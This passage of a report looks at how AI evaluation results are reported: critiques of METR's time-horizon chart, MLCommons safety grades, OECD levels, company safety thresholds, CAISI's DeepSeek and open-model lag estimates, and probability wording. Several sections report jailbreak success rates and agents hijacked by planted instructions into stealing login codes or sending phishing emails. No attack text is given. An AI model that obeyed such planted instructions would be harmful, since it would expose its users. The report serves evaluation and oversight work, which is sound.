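| Fit a different curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6; within 5–10% for most models | Lower for many recent models |
| Correct for noise in the human times | About 30% lower, plausibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, plausibly 0–50% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |

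Using only the private tasks lowered Opus 4.6's result from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from a few research tasks where the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

One of Barry's checks showed that a model could do strictly better and receive a worse headline number. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When Barry changed all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and almost doubles the 80%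 horizon, to over two hours.

Most of Barry's alternatives stayed inside METR's published confidence intervals, so a reader who had seen those intervals would not have been badly misled. But the alternatives mostly lowered the 50% horizon of recent models, so METR's central estimates for those models were probably somewhat high. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks matters more than these differences. It can often move the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

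Nguyen and Fithian examined whether the same proportional increase in task time always means the same increase in difficulty. They analysed the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

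One possible reason is that some of the shorter tasks may have taken people longer without being any harder for a model. METR notes that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, its human testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

The correction matters most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4, where some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Their statistical models also predicted unseen results better than the standard method on all 12 measures they used. But when they plotted a general ability score that doesn't depend on human time and rescaled it, it matched METR's chart almost exactly. METR's line may therefore be a good record of how fast models are improving, even if some of the time horizons on the chart are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute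 the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty could flatten again, or rise more steeply, among tasks longer than those METR has now.

### Is the slope the real finding?

METR answers many criticisms by saying that the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result. Kwa wrote that the most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, and the date when the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 working hours. The paper's extrapolation put that date at around 2030.

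An error in the human times can matter much less for the trend than for a single model's horizon. If METR had overstated every human time by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon would be 2.3 times too long, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. A forecast date would move by log₂(2.3) ≈ 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months.

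*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this with METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or from a guess. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the final results widened the confidence intervals for individual models by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

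METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, which would distort the long times more than the short ones. This possibility is still untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's essay in the AI publication Transformer, had already attacked the slope defence on similar grounds. Witkin argues that the errors are not the same for every task. METR recruited engineers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most were unlikely to win. The recruits also lacked experience with the code they worked on. When METR tested both groups on problems from its own software, its staff engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruits. If experts would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, the range of task lengths should be narrower and the growth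 slower.

Witkin is right to distinguish a constant error from one that grows with task length, since a growing error would lengthen the doubling time. As a rough calculation, suppose METR's times are right for one-minute tasks, but experts would finish eight-hour tasks five times faster, with the error growing steadily in between. The range between those tasks would shrink from a factor of 480 (8.9 doublings) to a factor of 96 (6.6 doublings), and a doubling time of 4 months would become 5.4 months. If experts were 18 times faster on the eight-hour tasks, it would become 7.5 months. That extreme case comes from people working on code they already knew, and horizons would still triple every year.

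Some of Witkin's other objections have held up better than others. He expected proper confidence intervals for the human times to be "enormous", but the November reanalysis found that including this uncertainty widened the models' intervals only modestly. But a reanalysis can't correct for an unrepresentative group of engineers. Witkin also estimated that nearly two-thirds of the tasks in METR's largest set might have leaked into training data in some form. Barry counts only 34 of the 228 tasks as public, and leaving them out made little difference for most models.

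Witkin's strongest point is about realism. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning the ways real work is harder than a tidy test, and no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. METR's defenders reply that other benchmarks show similar trends. In the comments on Transformer's site, Witkin answers that those benchmarks share many of METR's flaws, including guesses at how long tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them.

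Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI progress, was an early sceptic. He wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that the chart "hardly makes sense", although he accepted parts of it.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a newer challenge, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models handle employees' real work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

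These long horizons were converted from scores on Epoch's index, not measured by METR, so the conversion may account for part of the gap. Naam's comparison over time is harder for METR to answer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't settle the question, but if the slower growth continues, the growth rate on METR's tasks won't match the rate for ordinary work either. A defence that concedes the horizon lengths differ could then no longer rely on the trend.

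The growth rate has also changed. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and a four-month one by 8. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data and found that they fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The doubling time summarizes past progress on METR's tasks well, but on its own it is a weak basis for planning several years ahead.

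If a report to policymakers has room for only one number, the doubling time is still a better choice than any model's horizon. The sentence that gives the number also needs to state the conditions behind it: "In METR's tests, the length of software task that leading AI models complete half the time has recently doubled about every four months." This is longer than "AI capabilities are doubling every four months", but readers learn what is doubling, and specialists can check the claim.

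### METR's November 2026 update

METR stopped adding models to the original chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. On 20 November it published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, explains why the open-ended work matters. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check automatically. This is much harder for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and may take months to confirm. A chart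 built only from tasks that a computer can check could therefore keep rising while models improved much more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job.

METR tested this with tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Policymakers had a particular reason to care about such results because two weeks earlier METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had prompted fears that AI would soon improve itself without human help.

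Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been cautious about claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week between its models' results on METR's original tasks and their results on real work that its employees had assigned. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the gap.

The update's full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", so it gives two findings and no number. Someone who reads only the title will learn that progress is fast and that METR is less sure how to measure it, which is a fair warning after a year of people quoting horizons to the minute. But "harder to measure" is vaguer than what METR found. It could mean only that the tests have become too easy, whereas the results on judgment point to a real weakness. Newsroom America's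 headline makes that contrast much clearer by mentioning gains on "verifiable tasks" and a lag on "judgment". The article itself makes a small mistake, giving the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months instead of seven.

METR doesn't have a doubling time for judgment, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish. METR instead describes models' progress at evaluation design in words. It says their work was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful, so anyone quoting the phrase to a minister would need to explain where METR set the bar.

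## Do grades, thresholds and comparisons say more than scores?

METR described newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, which put the result in a category instead of giving a number. Grades, levels and thresholds do this more formally. They suit readers who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a chatbot for schools. If 12% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe, somebody still has to decide what rate is acceptable. A grade includes that judgement, so the reader depends on whoever set the cutoff.

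### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers, that measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons wanted a single overall grade to help non-technical people answer questions like "Should I buy this system?" The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, including violent crime, hate, defamation and weapons of mass destruction. A group of AI models marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and MLCommons turns the marks into a grade in four steps:

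1. Divide the number of unsafe answers by the total. This is the system's score.
2. Find the reference score. MLCommons takes small models whose weights anyone can download, picks the two that do best on the test, and uses the worse of their two scores.
3. Divide the system's score by the reference score.
4. Look up the grade.

| Grade | Rate of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less, whatever the reference |
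| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

Only the Excellent grade has a fixed standard. MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art", so a chatbot's grade can fall even if the chatbot doesn't change. If the reference rate of unsafe answers fell from 15% to 14%, a chatbot with 22% unsafe answers would drop from Good to Fair. MLCommons intends this, because it expects the reference to improve over time and raise the standard.

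The cut-offs can be more lenient than the word "Good" suggests. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, the line between Good and Fair is a failure rate of 16.7% for hate and 36.6% for weapons. A model could fail a third of the weapons prompts and still get a Good for that hazard. Some of those failures would be false alarms, because MLCommons designed its marking to miss as few unsafe answers as possible and accepts that it flags too many harmless ones.

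### A small change that costs a grade

MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* puts the cut-offs at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference score of about 15.4%. Suppose three invented systems each give 1,000 answers:

| System | Unsafe answers | Score | Ratio to reference | Grade |
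|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 7.8% | 0.51 | Good |
| B | 230 | 23.0% | 1.49 | Good |
| C | 233 | 23.3% | 1.51 | Fair |

System B gives almost three times as many unsafe answers as System A but gets the same grade, while System C gives just three more unsafe answers than B and gets a worse grade. The Wilson formula gives a range of 20.5% to 25.7% for B's score, so a different set of a thousand prompts could easily have reversed the order of B and C.

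Marking errors add to the problem. According to MLCommons, the jailbreak benchmark's marker has a 17.1% false-safe rate and a 29.7% false-unsafe rate. The AILuminate paper concedes that a result's margin of error can span several grades, but argues that the same bias affects the reference systems, which limits its effect on the ratio. That argument holds only if the marker errs about equally often on every system. If it wrongly flagged 29.7% of all harmless answers, a perfectly safe system would have 29.7% of its answers marked unsafe and get a Fair. Yet three systems earned a Very Good for safety. Either the error rate differs between systems, so the errors don't cancel out, or the 29.7% describes a narrower set of answers.

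The overall grade also hides how the hazards are weighted. Each counts for a twelfth, so an unsafe answer about defamation matters as much as one about nerve gas. A system that failed every weapons prompt and passed everything else would give 1,000 unsafe answers out of 12,000, or 8.3%, and would be graded Good against the reference of 15.4%. The separate weapons grade would show the problem, but a reader who looked only at the overall grade would miss it.

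When a grade affects sales, developers have a reason to aim for the grade itself. MLCommons keeps its official prompts and marking details secret, forbids developers from training a system simply to refuse the listed topics, and can ban those who break the rules. The secrecy makes gaming harder, but it also stops outside specialists from fully checking a grade.

The grades still made one important pattern easy to see. Under jailbreak attack, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade than they had for ordinary safety, and none was graded above Good. A procurement officer can act on that without knowing what a false-unsafe rate is. Evaluation Cards, a format for reporting test results, avoid the cut-off problem by assigning no grades, but then the officer has to choose the cut-off. A better compromise is to print the score and the nearest cut-off beside the grade, as in "Good (23.0% unsafe; Fair begins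 at 23.1%)".

### Five levels of ability

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, says in *From PISA to AI* that no one really knows whether a score of 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark means that AI is ready for use throughout the economy. Its AI Capability Indicators replace such scores with nine scales, for abilities such as language, creativity and vision. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, where AI can match every aspect of the human ability.

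OECD experts placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. To reach a level, a system must reliably meet most of the requirements in that level's description. For language, the experts put large language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly and invented facts. They settled on 3 because the models met most of the other requirements, though a stricter rule would have led to a 2 on the same evidence.

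The ratings also describe the best AI of any kind, so a single product may not have all of them. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while language models were typically at 2. A minister who hears that "AI is at level 3 for creativity" will probably think it refers to a chatbot. Similarly, the 2 for problem solving is based on older, rule-based software.

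The levels allow comparisons that a benchmark score doesn't. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD has compared them with the demands of occupations and found the smallest gap in office and administrative work. But the published ratings describe AI as of November 2024, before most reasoning models, and the OECD had planned to update them in early 2026, so anyone quoting a level should include its date.

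Experts also assign the letter grades in the AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* says that seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, and that the final grades are averages of their judgements. A company could earn a C+ in the Index and a Very Good from MLCommons without contradiction, because the Index grades its policies and conduct, while MLCommons grades its chatbot's answers.

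### What a threshold commits a company to

A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. A headline about a threshold reports both a finding and its consequence. "Threshold reached" means that the company must apply the safeguards it promised for that level, or hold the model back until it has them. "Not reached" means that the company's existing safeguards are enough under its own rules, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model is harmless. "Cannot be ruled out" means that the tests didn't settle the question, in which case a cautious company acts as if the model had reached the threshold.

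*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025, reported that Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give substantial help to someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although it had not established this. Anthropic therefore strengthened its security against theft of the model and its controls on questions about such weapons. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection, so the announcement reported one threshold as "cannot be ruled out" and the next as "not reached".

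OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the new product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a classification that required safeguards before release under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution.

A newspaper could easily shorten either statement to "company says its AI can help make bioweapons", which would present a precaution as a finding. The headline conclusion should make clear whether the company is reporting a finding or taking a precaution, as in "We could not rule out that the model has reached our threshold, so we have applied the stricter safeguards." It should also include the version of the rules, because companies revise them. The company usually writes the threshold, runs the tests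 and judges the result, and outsiders may disagree with that judgement, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for accelerating AI research.

### "12 times more likely"

Evaluators can also avoid setting a threshold by comparing one system with another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now lists it as CAISSI on its website. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

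NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were "12 times more likely" than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. It also reported that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The announcement gave no rates for either claim. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* supply some of them. The table also includes the jailbreak rates, which NIST did give in its announcement:

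| Test | DeepSeek | US models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to steal login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) |
| Model answers malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Model repeats misleading party narratives | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

The hijacking multiple passes this check. "12 times" could have meant 1.2% against 0.1%, but DeepSeek's rates were high enough to worry anyone giving an agent access to email. "Four times" is more misleading, because in English the DeepSeek model's rate was only about double the American one, and at least 88% of its answers in either language did not match the narratives. Phishing has no multiple because the comparison rate was zero. A headline with both rates, such as "94% against 8%", is as short as one with a multiple and much harder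 to misread.

The choice of comparison models also matters. Hartford, who develops uncensored open models, objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models. He overstates the point, since CAISI's comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. But one open model gives little basis for separating the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Hartford also complains, correctly, that outsiders can't reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks, though keeping them private stops developers from training on them.

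His complaint about political framing has some support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", but the report said, as MeriTalk noted, that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert", although CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company. Ten months later, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded.

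### How CAISI calculates a lag in months

In 2026 CAISI adopted a friendlier unit. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, trailed the American frontier by "about 8 months". To get there, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The models are the students, and the chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

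p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted ability into points on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, got 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

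Finally, CAISI plotted ability against release date and traced the American line back to a model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The chart shows this lag as a horizontal distance and the 460-point difference in ability as a vertical one.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes its figure more credible, but it still averages very different gaps. V4 Pro scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics test, and 44% against 78% on a private software test.

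Britain's AISI looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concluded in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. CAISI published its own results for one of the same models in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It named the closest American models without giving a lag, but their release dates imply one:

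| Open model | Tests | Closest US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
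| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely where they measured similar things. In "4 to 7 months", the 4 comes from short, isolated tasks and the 7 from a long attack on a simulated network, so the range isn't a margin of error, though it looks like one. A defender worried about long attacks should plan around the 7. Even 7 months is too low for DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the simulated network than an American model that was released seven months earlier and was itself behind the frontier.

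### What the months hide

Policymakers want to know how long they have to prepare, and they can learn that from a lag in months but not from a score. AISI treats the lag as the period in which defenders can use the best closed models before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards.

A lag measured in months can still give the wrong impression of the size of the gap. AISI reported that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. Over the same period, its estimate of how long the time horizon for hacking takes to double fell from 8 months to 4.7. At the older pace, a lag of 6–10 months means that the leading models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the newer pace, a lag of 4–7 months means 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough calculation suggests that the lag in months could be shrinking while open models fall slightly further behind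 in what they can do.

The lag is also measured from models that open developers have already matched, so it can miss larger gains made since. GLM-5.2 resembled a model from February 2026, but in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI measured 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a lag of 4 to 7 months only if one ignores the Mythos models, missing features and GLM's weaker performance on unfamiliar work.

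AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the April jumps, but early evidence suggests that one nearly did. In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That is close to CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview four months earlier, though the match is approximate because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. By then, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had reached 78%. On another hacking benchmark, CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, so its lag by that measure would be zero.

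Cost comparisons vary even more with the choice of rival. In 2025 CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. In 2026 it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that passed its filters for similar ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar results on AISI's narrow hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28.

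When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they described its gap to the frontier in words instead of months. The first finding in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that the model performs "significantly below" the frontier. Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 software flaws, while the leading models managed it on 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Moonshot planned to let anyone download it within days. A minister who heard only "significantly below" would have missed this risk, which matters more to a small business with poor security than how far Kimi K3 is behind the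 best American models.

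## How should uncertain and null results be put into words?

A phrase like "significantly below" can mean different things even to the people who agreed on it. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered this in 1951, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had told senior officials that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

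Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between. This troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board, then on its twenty-ninth estimate, had gone over the text together and believed it agreed.

### Giving words a number

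Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the problem with a table that matched phrases to odds. Their first version had 11 phrases, more than the evidence behind most estimates could justify, so they cut it to five. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned expressions like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this and deplored it. Wark's survey of analysts, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. "Possible" is still the worst of the common terms. According to the research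 review in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others near 50%.

Two large institutions now use scales like Kent's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, has seven likelihood terms. American intelligence agencies have seven as well, in a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scales don't match:

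| Kent, 1964 | IPCC, 2007 report | ODNI, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Virtually certain: over 99% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| – | Very likely: over 90% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: over 66% | Likely: 55–80% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: under 33% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
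| – | Very unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. If an AI evaluator writes "likely" without a number, readers have to guess which scale applies, and they may not know that such scales exist.

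### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on the strength of the evidence behind a judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. Someone who has never seen two AI models tested might also put the chance that one beats the other at 50%, but with very low confidence.

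The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from very low to very high. The level depends on how much evidence there is, how good and consistent it is, and how far experts agree. The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may notice "high" and "attack" and miss the rest.

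The rule came from complaints by senior officials, who were confused by assessments that mixed likelihood with confidence, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University. In 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, told analysts to separate the two in the President's daily briefing and other top-level products, and the rule was added to the directive in 2015. The confusion continued, and agencies kept issuing new guidance until at least December 2018. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default for most products.

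The university's paper explains part of the difficulty with an invented example. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and, in the next sentence, that confidence is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. Probability and confidence are easier to read in separate sentences, but they still depend on each other.

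When an AI evaluator reports a confidence level, the reason for it is more useful than the label. The American directive likewise instructs analysts to explain what causes the uncertainty and what new information would change the judgement. A minister can't act on "Confidence is moderate", but would learn what more testing would achieve from "We are unsure because the model had only ten attempts, and another fifty would settle it".

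A likelihood word can also hide how the number behind it was calculated. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that IPCC authors derive their likelihoods from two kinds of statistics. Frequentist methods, which produce confidence intervals, describe how often a procedure would be right if repeated many times. Bayesian methods start from an assumption about what is plausible and update it with data, which gives a probability that the claim itself is true. Dethier concludes that the IPCC's words express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim according to some method. The choice of method matters for AI evaluations too, because the same experiment can give a discouraging result under one and an encouraging result under the other.

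### What readers make of the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as intended. The 223 volunteers were recruited around the University of Illinois, and 60% were students. Each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the intended probability in each. One group saw only the sentences, while another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

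When the sentences had no numbers in them, 53% of the readers' estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. Printing the ranges in the text reduced this to 41%. The middle reader's estimates also moved towards the intended meaning:

| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
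| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of readers thought "very likely" could mean less than 70%, which is almost certainly lower than the IPCC intended.

The table of definitions helped surprisingly little. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought a term could mean. For the four terms above, only 6% of these ranges fell entirely within the IPCC's definition when readers had no table, and 13.5% did when the table was one click away. If an evaluator defines "likely" in a glossary at the back of a report, most readers will probably keep using their own definition.

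The results for the two "unlikely" terms are less reliable than the others. To get enough examples, Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences, and some became double negatives, such as a claim that it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Some readers may have lost track of what was unlikely.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises, for an IPCC meeting, a much larger study that found the same pattern. The study collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical ranges reduced the gap and made the terms' meanings more similar across languages, which matters for any report that several governments will translate.

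Budescu recommended printing a range beside every likelihood term and letting authors narrow it when the evidence is good, as in "likely (65–75%)". He also wanted the IPCC to move its cut-offs closer to ordinary usage. Among Australian and British readers, the official definitions matched about 26% of interpretations, while cut-offs based on how Americans use the words matched about 40%. Even the American-based cut-offs failed to match most interpretations, so the number still has to appear beside the word.

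People prefer to communicate uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers, according to research reviewed in *Words or Numbers?* (2025). They prefer to use words partly because a vague forecast does less damage to their credibility if it turns out wrong. In the paper's own laboratory experiment, people made different decisions when given verbal and numerical versions of medium and high probabilities, even when they had translated the words into the intended number. Teaching officials what "likely" means may therefore not be enough to make them decide as they would if given the number.

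### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators may also worry that reporting a range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Some participants saw only that number. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and the rest read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The small drop for the range could have been due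 to chance.

Combining the four online experiments gave clearer results. The differences below are measured in standard deviations, which show how much people's answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Fall in trust in the number | Fall in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
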